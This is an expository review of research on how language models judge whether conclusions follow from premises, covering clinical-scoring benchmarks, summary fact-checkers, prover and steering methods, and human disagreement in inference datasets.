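For *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) wrote 94 cases of this kind for 16 scoring systems. They tested eight models, each only on the systems it could explain correctly, so that mistakes would not come from not knowing the rules. The models could answer that the patient met the criterion, that the patient did not meet it, or that it was impossible to determine. The table shows the totals for all eight models when they reasoned step by step.

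| Information about the patient | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 226 | 2 (1%) |
| Incomplete, but enough to settle the answer | 214 | 21 (10%) |
| Incomplete, and not enough | 226 | 102 (45%) |

Every mistake in the last row is a premature judgement. In one, Gemini 3 Pro was asked whether a patient's pancreatitis was severe, which required at least three of eight signs. Four signs were absent and nobody had tested for the other four. The model answered that the patient did not meet the criterion, on the grounds that three of the four untested signs would have to be abnormal and this was unlikely. Its task was to judge whether the score was enough to decide, and it gave a reasonable guess about the patient instead. In 102 of the 125 wrong answers in the table, the models filled in missing information in this way.

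In most of the 21 mistakes in the middle row, the model was too cautious. For example, GPT-5.2 had four of the five parts of a newborn's Apgar score, which doctors use to check a baby's condition just after birth. The four parts came to 7 points, which is already enough to count as normal. The model replied that it could not determine the answer because the description did not mention muscle tone.

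GPT-5.2 was right about 3 of the 28 unsettled cases when it answered without reasoning first, and 16 when it reasoned step by step. A stern warning to choose "unable to determine" when unsure helped most models with the unsettled cases, but some then did worse on the settled ones. Across models and prompts, accuracy on one kind of case tended to be lower when accuracy on the other was higher (a rank correlation of −0.45). The models seem to have become more cautious or less cautious overall, but not much better at telling the two kinds apart.

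Doctors sometimes leave a finding out of their notes because it is absent, so it can be reasonable to infer that a patient doesn't have a disease the notes don't mention. This reasoning does not apply to the pancreatitis case, where the missing items were blood tests with no results.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

Nobody can read every summary against its source, so developers use automatic checkers, many of which rely on natural language inference. A typical checker works like this:

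1. It splits the summary into sentences or smaller claims.
2. It pairs each claim, as the conclusion, with passages from the source, as premises.
3. A classifier or a large language model estimates the probability that each passage entails the claim.
4. The checker keeps the highest of these probabilities and flags the claim if it falls below a threshold.

Neutral and contradicted claims both count as unsupported. A checker that mistakes plausible neutral claims for entailed ones will therefore approve the kind of sentence that summarising models tend to add.

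Suppose that a checker missed a fifth of unsupported claims when its developers tested it on altered names and numbers, which are easy to spot. It may miss more when the unsupported claims are plausible generalisations. If a set of summaries contains 20 such claims, the checker would miss four at the rate found in testing. If it misses 15 instead, it will report only five of the 20. A developer who uses its scores to choose between models, or to train one, would then reward plausible overstatement.

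The biases described earlier make overclaiming a realistic worry. The models McKenna and colleagues tested more readily accepted conclusions that they already treated as true, and conclusions worded more commonly than the premise. A generalisation in a summary is often familiar and in more common words than the source. The contract study is close to a direct test, because deciding whether a clause entails a statement is the same job as checking a summary against its source. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly approved a fifth of all the pairs in that study.

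Asking a model to check its own answer can create false confidence in a wrong one. Watanabe and colleagues showed each model its earlier answers in a new session and asked whether they were correct. OpenAI's o3-pro approved all 32 of its one-step answers to the unsettled cases, though only 11 were right. GPT-5.2 approved 18 of its 28, of which two were right. A different model might catch some of these mistakes, but all eight models tended to make the same kind of mistake.

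Using a large language model as the judge brings further problems. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists two known ones, a preference for the model's own writing and judgments that can change with the order of the summaries. It also notes that several studies found fewer hallucinations, or unsupported statements, in models' summaries than in people's. Models could invent fewer names and figures than people do and still draw broader conclusions.

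Even a checker without these biases can miss an overstatement if it only checks whether a claim has support. Singha Roy and colleagues point out that a conclusion may be too strong even when every cited document supports it, because the same documents contain limits that the report leaves out. A checker that keeps only the best-matching passage will not take those limits into account.

Some systems look for suspicious wording instead. *meta-pipe* (2026), which uses AI to write reviews of medical research, scans its drafts for 12 patterns. These include causal verbs such as "led to" in accounts of non-randomised studies, and advice for all cancer patients based on a study of one type of breast cancer. Such rules don't depend on whether a claim sounds true. But a scan for "caused" and "led to" could easily miss "The drug relieves pain in adults", which makes a causal claim without either phrase.

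## What reduces the mistake, and at what cost?

A checker can share the faults of the model it checks, so many researchers try to improve the judgement itself. They have a model reason in writing before it answers, pass the logic to a separate program, train the model on arguments without familiar content, or change its activations while it runs. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from syllogisms, where researchers can be sure which conclusions follow.

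### Reasoning in writing

Written reasoning greatly reduced the content effects in the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 5,000 valid Japanese syllogisms whose conclusions contradict common beliefs.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning effort | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking switched off | 99.6% |
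| Qwen3-32B, thinking switched on | 99.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning effort | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum reasoning effort | 69.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 7.2% |

GPT-5-nano provides the clearest evidence that written reasoning helps, because the same model scored almost 30 points higher when it had more room to reason. Qwen3-32B did equally well with its thinking switched off, so its high score may come more from its training. But the prompt did not forbid explanations, so the model may also have reasoned in its visible answer.

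The correct answer to every item is "yes", so a program that always printed "yes" would score 100%. Claude 3 Opus scored 7% because it rejected nearly every argument. The test measures how often models reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. It contains no invalid arguments, so it cannot measure false entailment, and its 5,000 items cannot support Nguyen and colleagues' claim that some models "often favor believable but invalid conclusions". Qwen2.5-7B's results, discussed earlier, showed that one error rate cannot substitute for the other.

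Nguyen and colleagues also retested 100 items that GPT-4o had got wrong, using different prompts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 87 of them. Repeating the original prompt corrected only five, so chance explains little of the improvement. A prompt that warned of a possible conflict with belief and asked for strict logic corrected 76. But simply making the question more polite corrected 65, although politeness has no bearing on logic. GPT-4o's answers evidently depended a good deal on wording, and some of the benefit of the step-by-step prompt may have come from its wording too. The right answer was always "yes", so any prompt that made the model more likely to agree would also have corrected more answers.

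Russin and colleagues found better evidence of how written reasoning helps. Their rankings of familiar things, such as countries by population, had right answers in both directions. When the given order reversed the real one, accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning in 98 of 110 combinations of a model and a ranking. Longer chains of statements needed more reasoning. The researchers disabled 32 attention heads in Qwen3-32B that read the given statements during reasoning. The model's accuracy after reasoning fell, but its recall of the real order hardly changed. Erasing the direction in its activations that recorded the real order had the opposite effect. Written reasoning seems to help by making the model reread the given statements.

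### When the reasoning brings in a fact of its own

Going back to the premises does not stop a model from adding to them. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives the earlier argument about cows and birds in full: all cows are mammals, and some mammals are not birds, so no birds are cows. The argument is invalid because the premises leave open whether some birds are cows. The model reasoned that a bird is not a mammal, which the premises do not state, and therefore cannot be a cow.

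That reasoning is correct, but it uses a premise that was not in the argument. The conclusion would follow if "no birds are mammals" were added. The model used background information about birds to repair the faulty argument, then evaluated the repaired version. Because the steps are visible, a reader can catch the repair by comparing each one with the premises, which is impossible with a one-word answer.

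The study measured such failures with bias-penalised accuracy, which is accuracy multiplied by one minus the gap in accuracy between arguments on which logic and belief agree and arguments on which they conflict. A model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 30 points would score 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. Step-by-step reasoning raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 51% to 82% and that of Gemma 2 9B from 52% to 70%, but that of Mistral 7B only from 30% to 34%. These are small models, and they were instructed to finish within a few sentences, so the results are weak evidence about models trained to reason at length.

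Worked examples of good reasoning may not help either. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, gave Meta's Llama 4 Maverick seven solved syllogisms and measured a content effect of 3.8 points. When the examples included written reasoning, one of them warning explicitly against believable conclusions, the effect was 10.1 points. The increase could be partly noise, because the comparison used only 200 items. By the earlier formula, an unbiased model with about 85% accuracy would be expected to show an effect of 5.7 points by chance on a test of that size.

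Longer reasoning has also failed to help with some other biases. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models business decisions containing irrelevant details, such as an arbitrary number that might influence an estimate. The details' influence did not reliably shrink as the models reasoned for longer. Premises alone cannot settle these decisions, so a model cannot check its answer against the text as it can with a syllogism.

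None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The closest results come from the SemEval competition on syllogisms, where Gemini 3 Flash made very few mistakes on the English items even when it judged them directly. *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one mistake in 191 for an unnamed strong commercial model. We can learn little more about such models from short English syllogisms. The medical cases described earlier remain harder, even with step-by-step reasoning.

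### Handing the logic to a prover

A theorem prover has no background knowledge about birds that could affect its conclusions. It works on formulas, so something has to translate the sentences into formulas first. Kartáč and colleagues used Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small reasoning model, for the translation and a program called Prover9 for the logic.

One of their items has the premises that no computer is a tablet and that all tablets are electronic devices, and the conclusion that some electronic devices are not computers. In the formulas below, ∀x means "for every thing x", ∃x means "there is a thing x", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

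1. The model translates the first premise: ∀x (computer(x) → ¬tablet(x)).
2. In a separate request, it translates the second, using the same names: ∀x (tablet(x) → electronicDevice(x)).
3. It translates the conclusion: ∃x (electronicDevice(x) ∧ ¬computer(x)).
4. A simple program adds that each category has members, including ∃x tablet(x), because the competition assumes this.
5. Prover9 looks for a proof. Take any tablet. By the second premise it is an electronic device. If it were a computer, the first premise would make it not a tablet, so it is not a computer. The conclusion follows.

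The system got this item wrong. When translating the conclusion, the model wrote "noncomputer(x)" instead of "¬computer(x)". Prover9 treats "noncomputer" as a new name unrelated to "computer", even though a reader would take the two expressions to mean the same thing. Prover9 therefore could not find a proof, and the system called a valid argument invalid.

To see how much the prover contributed, the team ran three versions of the system on 500 syllogisms.

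| How the system reached its verdict | Accuracy | Content effect (SemEval) |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote formulas and Prover9 judged them | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| The model wrote formulas and then judged them itself | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| The model judged the original sentences | 84.2% | 14.7 |

At least ten of the 500 labels were wrong, which is far too few to explain a difference of more than 11 points. The small model was good at translating but much worse at judging, even when given its own formulas. This may be because the formulas still contain words such as "computer" and "tablet", which let belief affect the verdict. Rerunning the second version with letters in place of the words would test this.

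The notation also affected accuracy. The model wrote its formulas in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics that is common in training text, and fixed rules converted them for Prover9. When the team asked for Prover9's own notation directly, 18% of the formulas contained syntax errors and accuracy fell to 86.0%. Syntax errors are easy to notice because the prover cannot read the formula, whereas a misreading such as "noncomputer" produces a readable formula with the wrong meaning.

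### Why translation errors mostly point one way

Akinfaderin and Diallo used a different program, Z3, which works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together. By the definition of entailment, the conclusion follows if the premises can all be true together, but not when the conclusion is false.

By itself, the solver was right 74.7% of the time, with 97.6% accuracy on invalid arguments but only 52.2% on valid ones. The errors came from a language model that misread the sentences, not from Z3's logic. The model took "there are no humans that are not made of glass" to mean that no humans are made of glass, and it treated "the class of birds" as a different category from "birds".

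Translation errors produce missed entailments far more often than false ones. The conclusion of a valid argument depends on how its premises connect, so almost any misreading breaks the connection and the solver rejects the argument. A random misreading of an invalid argument is unlikely to create a connection that wasn't there. The contract study described earlier found the same shift toward missed entailments when its models translated clauses into formal logic.

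To limit the damage, Akinfaderin and Diallo consulted the solver only when other judges disagreed. Five combinations of a model and a prompt voted on each of 960 syllogisms, and Z3 decided the 76 cases in which the vote was three to two. It overruled the majority 30 times, correctly in 19 cases and wrongly in 11. These error rates follow from their published accuracies:

| Method | False entailments, believable | False entailments, unbelievable | Missed entailments, believable | Missed entailments, unbelievable |
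|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 9.8% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Vote, with Z3 for close calls | 5.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| Z3 alone | 2.0% | 2.8% | 49.5% | 46.1% |

Using the Z3 solver for close calls nearly halved the false entailments with believable conclusions, but the system missed somewhat more valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. All 11 of the solver's wrong decisions were rejections of valid arguments, and eight of those involved unbelievable content. Belief may therefore still influence the result by making a model misread an absurd premise. Because the solver was used only for close calls, it also could not correct mistakes that all five voters shared.

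Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the job. Suppose a summary contains 80 supported claims and 20 plausible but unsupported ones, and the error rates in the table apply. The vote of five would let through two unsupported claims and wrongly flag about three supported ones. Adding Z3 for close calls would let through one and wrongly flag three or four. Z3 alone would usually let through none, but it would flag 40 supported claims, and a person would have to check each of those against the source.

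### A table of valid forms

Checking a standard syllogism does not require a prover, because a program can look up the answer in a table. The two premises and the conclusion can each take four forms, which gives 64 combinations, and the category that the premises share can be positioned in them in four ways. That makes 256 possible syllogisms, of which 24 are valid by traditional rules.

Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form, such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A". Their system then used fixed rules to identify which of the 256 forms the argument had and looked up whether that form was valid. It made no mistakes on the English test of validity, scoring 100. For the multilingual test, the model first translated words such as "all" and "not" into English but left the category names in the original language, and the system again scored 100.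 Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also scored 100 in English by looking up the 24 valid forms.

Accuracy depended on the choice of standard form. In early trials by Muhamad and colleagues, it was 92.1% with the original sentences, 96.9% with logical formulas and 99.0% with plain syllogistic sentences. They think formulas remove content but are harder to write and read correctly.

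The answer key and the table both follow Aristotle's rules, so they agree partly because they share conventions. On items like the earlier one about birds, fish and animals, a system that follows those rules closely will agree with the key, while a system that follows the definition of entailment will not.

Accuracy fell to 90.6% when the multilingual items contained extra premises. Some errors arose because the model picked an irrelevant sentence as one of its two premises. Without the translation step, the matching rules also treated the Italian words for "plant" and "plants" as different categories.

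Ordinary text fits the table much less well. The premise "60 of the 100 adults in the trial had less pain after taking the drug" is not in any of the four forms, and concluding that more than half of them had less pain takes arithmetic. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube" only with an added fact about buying. A worked example in the paper by Muhamad and colleagues accidentally shows what can happen when sentences do not fit. Its premises are that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and that any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline, and its conclusion is that all cats are animals. With the letters filled in, the standard version is "all felines are animals; all cats are animals; so all cats are felines." This version omits the premises about chasing mice and reaches a different conclusion. The change may be an editing slip, but the lookup would have given a definite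 verdict on the wrong argument.

Provers can handle many more sentences than the table because their formulas can express relations and longer chains of reasoning. Someone still has to supply the unstated facts, such as that dogs are animals. If a language model supplies them, the original problem can return. The model may add the step in dispute along with the harmless facts, for example that what helped the adults in the trial helps adults in general.

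Generics carry a similar risk. Suppose a leaflet says that a drug relieves pain in adults, and an adult patient named Mary wants to know whether it will relieve hers. A model could translate the leaflet as ∀x (adult(x) → relieved(x)), which means that the drug works for every adult. The prover would then correctly derive that it will work for Mary. The leaflet doesn't entail that conclusion, but a reader might trust it more because it comes with a proof.

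### Training on arguments without familiar content

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. If those examples use invented words or placeholders, the model can't use plausibility to find the right answer, so training more strongly favors learning the logical form.

Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the largest content effect in the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues. They replaced the real things in their training syllogisms with abstract placeholders and trained a small set of added parameters, leaving the original model unchanged. On the English SemEval test, the trained model was right 96.34% of the time, with a content effect of 2.15. An unbiased model with that accuracy would average about 3.1 by chance, so the test gives no sign that belief still affected the trained model's answers. They report that other methods,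 including better prompts, a vote over repeated answers and structured written reasoning, worked less well.

Combining the small model's answers with those of the unnamed commercial model also helped. The small model corrected the larger one on a single disagreement, and the combined answers scored 100. One correction is too little evidence that the small model would usually be right when the two disagree.

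Results from before 2025 were less complete. According to *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, the 2024 study by Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi found that having models write out their reasoning and fine-tuning them both improved accuracy on syllogisms, but neither fully removed the influence of belief.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared its own method with fine-tuning. The researchers trained models on each English argument twice, once with real words and once with letters. The scores are bias-penalised accuracies. The last column covers Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

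| Model | English, before | English, after | Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 99 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 99 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 88 | 54 |

The scores in English are impressive, but what the models learnt carried over only partly to languages that are scarce in training text. The test arguments also closely resembled the training arguments. Both came from the same collection, built from 24 logical forms, and the researchers balanced the split by validity without holding out any forms for testing. A model could therefore do well by learning which patterns to accept. Checking whether it had learnt more would require testing it on new forms of argument, and then on ordinary passages where a plausible conclusion does not follow.

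Removing familiar content helps, but it does not by itself make a model logical. The same study tested six models, without any extra training, on arguments that used letters instead of real words. Their average score was about 86, compared with 58 for real words, so belief had been lowering their scores considerably. But Mistral 7B still accepted about 29% of the invalid arguments. It also accepted every valid one, which suggests that it was too ready to say "valid" whatever the content.

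### Changing the activations

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* computed its vector by subtracting the average activations before wrong answers from the average before correct ones. The researchers added the vector to eight small models at strengths from −3 to 3 and tested each model on 2,400 syllogisms. The table shows four of the results at the best strength.

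| Model | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58% → 74% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% → 85% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% → 83% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% → 90% | 5.4 → 1.0 |

For two other models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B, no strength was better than leaving the model alone.

Belief bias may have fallen less than the reported content effect. Like SemEval's measure, the content effect also rises when a model answers "valid" too readily, whatever the content. The researchers found that applying the vector with negative strength made models more accurate on valid arguments, while positive strength made them more accurate on invalid ones. The vector seems to partly control how readily the model answers "valid". Adjusting that readiness to a better level would lower the reported content effect even if belief influenced the answers as much as before.

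The researchers therefore developed a method that sets the dial separately for each argument:

1. They store the model's activations for a set of training arguments whose validity they know.
2. For a new argument, they find the stored activations most similar to the new ones.
3. If most of those belong to valid arguments, they steer towards accuracy on valid arguments, and otherwise towards accuracy on invalid ones.

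This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 78% to 93% and cut its content effect from 17.5 to 4.0. But the second and third steps act as a separate validity classifier, which compares the argument with labelled examples and pushes the model towards the classifier's answer. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the classifier. Reporting the accuracy of the comparison without the language model would show how much.

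*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* tried to make the activations for an argument about flowers and water look like those for the same argument about X and Y:

1. The researchers recorded a model's activations for paired arguments, one with real words and one with letters.
2. They trained a small network to predict, from the activations for the real words, those for an argument in letters with the same validity. They also trained it to stay away from the activations for arguments with the opposite validity.
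3. Given a new argument, the model reads it once and the network predicts a target.
4. The model reads the argument again while the researchers blend the target into its activations in several middle layers.

In English, the average bias-penalised accuracy of six models rose from 58 to 97. Although the networks were trained only on English, the average also rose from 48 to 86 in six other widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, and from 52 to 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

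The English result is higher than the models' average of 86 on arguments actually written in letters. Imitating the activations from those arguments should not have produced a higher score than the originals. The researchers attribute the difference to a reduction in noise. A simpler possibility is that the network learnt from the validity labels in its training data and passed the model information about whether each argument was valid. In a further test, the researchers trained separate networks for valid and invalid arguments and used the answer key to choose between them. Accuracy in the six widely used languages was then about 100%, as one would expect if the intervention can give a model the answer.

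Neither study shows that steering helps with a conclusion about a drug trial or a contract. The first also tested steering on two other kinds of reasoning problem. On one of these, ProntoQA, which requires deductions from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Steering also made ordinary text harder for the models to predict, raising perplexity by 2% to 12% depending on the model and the language.

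The method based on letters raised perplexity by no more than about 5% at the strengths that worked best. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, more on factual subjects such as geography than on reasoning subjects such as formal logic, as one would expect from a method designed to suppress content. The operator can switch steering off for tasks that require factual knowledge, but many real tasks require both knowledge and reasoning. For example, to judge whether a report supports a claim, the model needs to know what the words in the report mean.

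### What users would pay

Written reasoning takes computing time on every question, and more on harder ones. Using a prover adds requests to a model. Kartáč and colleagues made a separate request for each sentence, but translating the whole syllogism at once gave almost the same accuracy (95.81% compared with 95.83%), so some of these requests are avoidable. The vote of five requires five judgements before the solver can run. Steering with a predicted target requires the model to read every argument twice. Fine-tuning takes most of its computing time at the start and adds little afterwards.

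The choice of method also depends on access to the model. Steering requires reading and changing a model's activations, which users of most commercial models cannot do. They can still ask the model to reason in writing or to translate sentences for a prover.

A model that judges more strictly may also reject conclusions that a reader would accept. In the medical cases, warnings to be careful made some models withhold a conclusion even when the facts settled the answer. The first steering study also used a test called Rulebreakers, in which strictly following the rules of logic can lead to a conclusion that conflicts with the facts. After steering, Gemma 2 9B's score on this test fell from 92.0% to 85.6%, and Llama 3.2 1B's fell by 1.6 points. Training for reasoning can have a similar effect. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) found that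 reasoning models followed formal logic in cases where people ordinarily would not.

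## When is it right to conclude more than was stated?

When a host says "you may have cake or fruit", a guest concludes that they may have cake. This does not follow in the standard logic of permission, because the sentence would be true even if the host allowed only fruit. Rejecting the conclusion would be correct by that logic, but it would misinterpret the host. Strict tests therefore count as errors some answers that any competent listener would give, and a method that makes models stricter can remove good answers along with bad ones.

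### What speakers convey without saying it

If a teacher says that some students passed, listeners usually conclude that not all did. Linguists call this an implicature, a conclusion that listeners draw from a speaker's choice of one statement over another. The philosopher John Stuart Mill explained the reasoning in 1867, in a passage quoted in *Saying, meaning, and implicating*. Someone who says "I saw some of your children today" probably did not see them all, since otherwise they would have said so. Mill added that this inference works only if the speaker knew whether those were all the children. A teacher who has marked only half the papers can say that some students passed without suggesting anything about the rest.

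By the strict definition, "some students passed" does not entail "not all students passed", because "some" means at least one and the premise is still true if everyone passed. "Not all students passed" is an implicature, which a speaker can cancel without contradiction. In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) give the example "Some soldiers were killed", which a reporter could follow with "In fact we fear that all of them are dead". Trying to cancel an entailment this way produces a contradiction, as in "All the students passed; in fact, one failed".

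The habit of concluding more than was stated can also make a reader miss an entailment. If there are any students, "all the students passed" entails "some students passed", but a reader who takes "some" to mean "some but not all" will reject the inference.

A presupposition is what a sentence takes for granted. "Kerry realized that Bush was right" and "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" both convey that Bush was right, but "Kerry didn't show that Bush was right" does not. On traditional accounts, the negative sentence with "realize" can be true even if its presupposition is not, so a strict label would be neutral, though a reader would say that the conclusion follows. Zaenen and colleagues want tests to count such conclusions because the writer is committed to them. Journalists often supply background facts in this form, and small differences in wording matter. A journalist who writes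 "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" is committed to the claim about Ames, but would not be if the sentence began "According to the press".

### The first tests asked what a reader would infer

The task that became natural language inference began in 2005 as a competition called Recognising Textual Entailment, run by PASCAL, a European research network. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) defines a text T as entailing a hypothesis H if people who read T would normally conclude that H is "most likely true". The definition assumes that the reader has common background knowledge.

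One of the organisers' texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal. The answer key lists the conclusion that the cardinal died in 1993 as correct. The organisers acknowledge that he could have been badly wounded and died in 1994, but they told annotators to accept very probable conclusions. Plausibility was part of the standard from the start, since an earlier version of the paper, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), includes the same instruction to annotators, although it defines the task without the words "most likely".

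Plausibility here meant how likely the conclusion is given the text. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, 2011), which describes a later round, makes this explicit. A reader may combine the text with prior knowledge, but "knowledge alone cannot entail H", where H is the conclusion. So "a man is singing into a microphone" still does not entail that Paris is the capital of France, even though the reader knows that it is.

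Zaenen and colleagues thought the original definition was too loose. The answer key accepted that if hippos often come into conflict with people, then hippos attack people, although there are other kinds of conflict. They asked for a clearer account of which knowledge and kinds of inference should count. The computer scientist Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained people, and that programs should learn the inferences people make in practice. Most of the large datasets that came later, including SNLI, followed Manning's approach.

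Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* that readers also infer things that a text does not support. Most people would infer from the sentence "All your base are belong to us" that the writer is not a native speaker of English, but they infer this from its grammar, not its meaning. Korman and colleagues propose that a text T entails a hypothesis H if a typical reader would be justified in inferring what H means from what T means.

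Requiring inferences to be justified also excludes common fallacies, while still allowing implicatures and sensible guesses. In the 1983 experiments on belief bias, most students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. If the standard were whatever readers typically infer, such an error could count as the right answer.

### People disagree, and keep disagreeing

The organisers of the first competition removed much of the disagreement among readers from their data. Two annotators judged each pair, and the organisers discarded the 20% on which the annotators disagreed, then another 13% that seemed controversial. One participating team later judged the whole test set themselves and agreed with 95% of the labels, but that figure excludes the third of the original pairs that had been discarded.

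Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such disagreement is just carelessness. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Careless ratings should scatter around a single value, while a real difference in interpretation should produce two clusters. For each pair, they fit two models to all but ten of the ratings, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted the remaining ten.

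The ratings for most pairs formed a single cluster, but about 20% of pairs had a substantial second one. Where the two models differed, the one with several curves usually predicted the new ratings better, so the clusters were not just due to who happened to answer. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

In a separate experiment, people disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Tiredness from reading longer texts could explain some of the increase. But tiredness should scatter the ratings, and the evidence that they formed separate clusters was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

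The raters were told only to use their best judgement about how likely the second sentence was, so some of their disagreement may have been about how strict to be. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, used the stricter options "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and "neither". They collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, choosing pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. If the old labels for those pairs were wrong, then at least about 4% of all labels in SNLI's development set and 5% in MultiNLI's were wrong.

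| Premise | Conclusion | Original label | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise | The person is falling to safety with the parachute | Entailment | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | Entailment | 93 neutral, 7 entailment |
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of pistols | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols | Neutral | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

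People accept some likely conclusions that were not stated and reject others. Nearly all of them noticed that a woman wearing headphones might not be listening to music, but nearly all accepted that Adrin was preparing to fire, although he might only have been making a threat.

### Scoring against everyone's answers

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose that tests should compare a model's probabilities with the whole spread of human answers. One way is to use cross-entropy:

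cross-entropy = −Σ h × ln(m)

Here h is the share of people who chose a label, m is the probability the model gave it, and the sum runs over the labels. Lower scores are better. On the parachute item, a model that is 95% sure of entailment and gives neutral 5% scores 1.52, while one that splits its probability equally between the two scores 0.69. On the headphones item, a model that is 95% sure of neutral scores 0.26, while an even split again scores 0.69. A model therefore scores better if it is more confident on items where people agree more. With majority labels, a single vote could decide the correct answer to the parachute item.

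Nine models, all from 2020 or earlier, did badly on such measures. Nie and colleagues used a distance that is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. On the MultiNLI pairs, a fresh group of 100 people came within 0.07 of the first group. The best model's distance from the first group was 0.31, no better than giving all three labels equal probability. The models' accuracy at predicting the majority label also fell from about 90% on the items where people agreed most to about 50% on those where they agreed least.

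Scoring against everyone's answers has its own weakness because it treats a shared mistake as a legitimate opinion. If 92% of people accept an invalid argument, the best-scoring model gives "it follows" a probability of 92%. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) offers a way to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement by sorting the causes into uncertainty about what a sentence means, gaps in the guidelines and the behaviour of annotators. A test should preserve disagreement about meaning, such as whether swatting is forceful. Clearer guidelines should reduce disagreement about how strict to be, but the contract annotators and the disputed SemEval labels showed that some will remain. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) likewise argues that modelling the spread of answers is not enough without knowing why people differ.

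### Formal and everyday answers compared

Ozeki and colleagues measured which standard models follow when nobody specifies one. They chose ten patterns of inference from logic, philosophy and linguistics. Google's Gemini 3 Flash generated examples of each pattern, and annotators trained in logic picked the best 20, which made 200 items. On four of the patterns, formal logic and everyday judgement agree. On the other six they conflict:

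| Example | Formal logic | Everyday judgement | Reasoning models: everyday answer | Other models: everyday answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 is not 5. So if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. | Follows | Does not | 1% | 40% |
| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | Follows | Does not | 13% | 50% |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | Does not | Follows | 36% | 80% |
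| It might be raining or snowing. So it might be raining. | Does not | Follows | 59% | 97% |
| You may take the train. So you may also not take it. | Does not | Follows | 16% | 38% |
| It might be raining. So it might not be raining. | Does not | Follows | 3% | 42% |

The conclusion about the blue car follows formally because logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. The obligation to tell the truth or lie follows because anyone who tells the truth does one or the other. The last two examples are implicatures. A speaker who knew it was raining would have said so instead of saying "might".

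The percentages come from four reasoning models and three others that wrote out their reasoning when asked. For the 120 items on which the standards conflict, the researchers calculated a formalist bias:

FB = share of formal answers − share of everyday answers

The score runs from −1 to 1, and an answer of "undetermined" counts toward neither share. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the formal answer 83.9% of the time and the everyday one 8.9%, so its score was 0.75. The researchers then repeated the test, once telling the models to use strict formal logic and ignore conversational interpretations, and once telling them to consider what people would naturally infer.

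| Model | No standard named | Told to be formal | Told to be everyday |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
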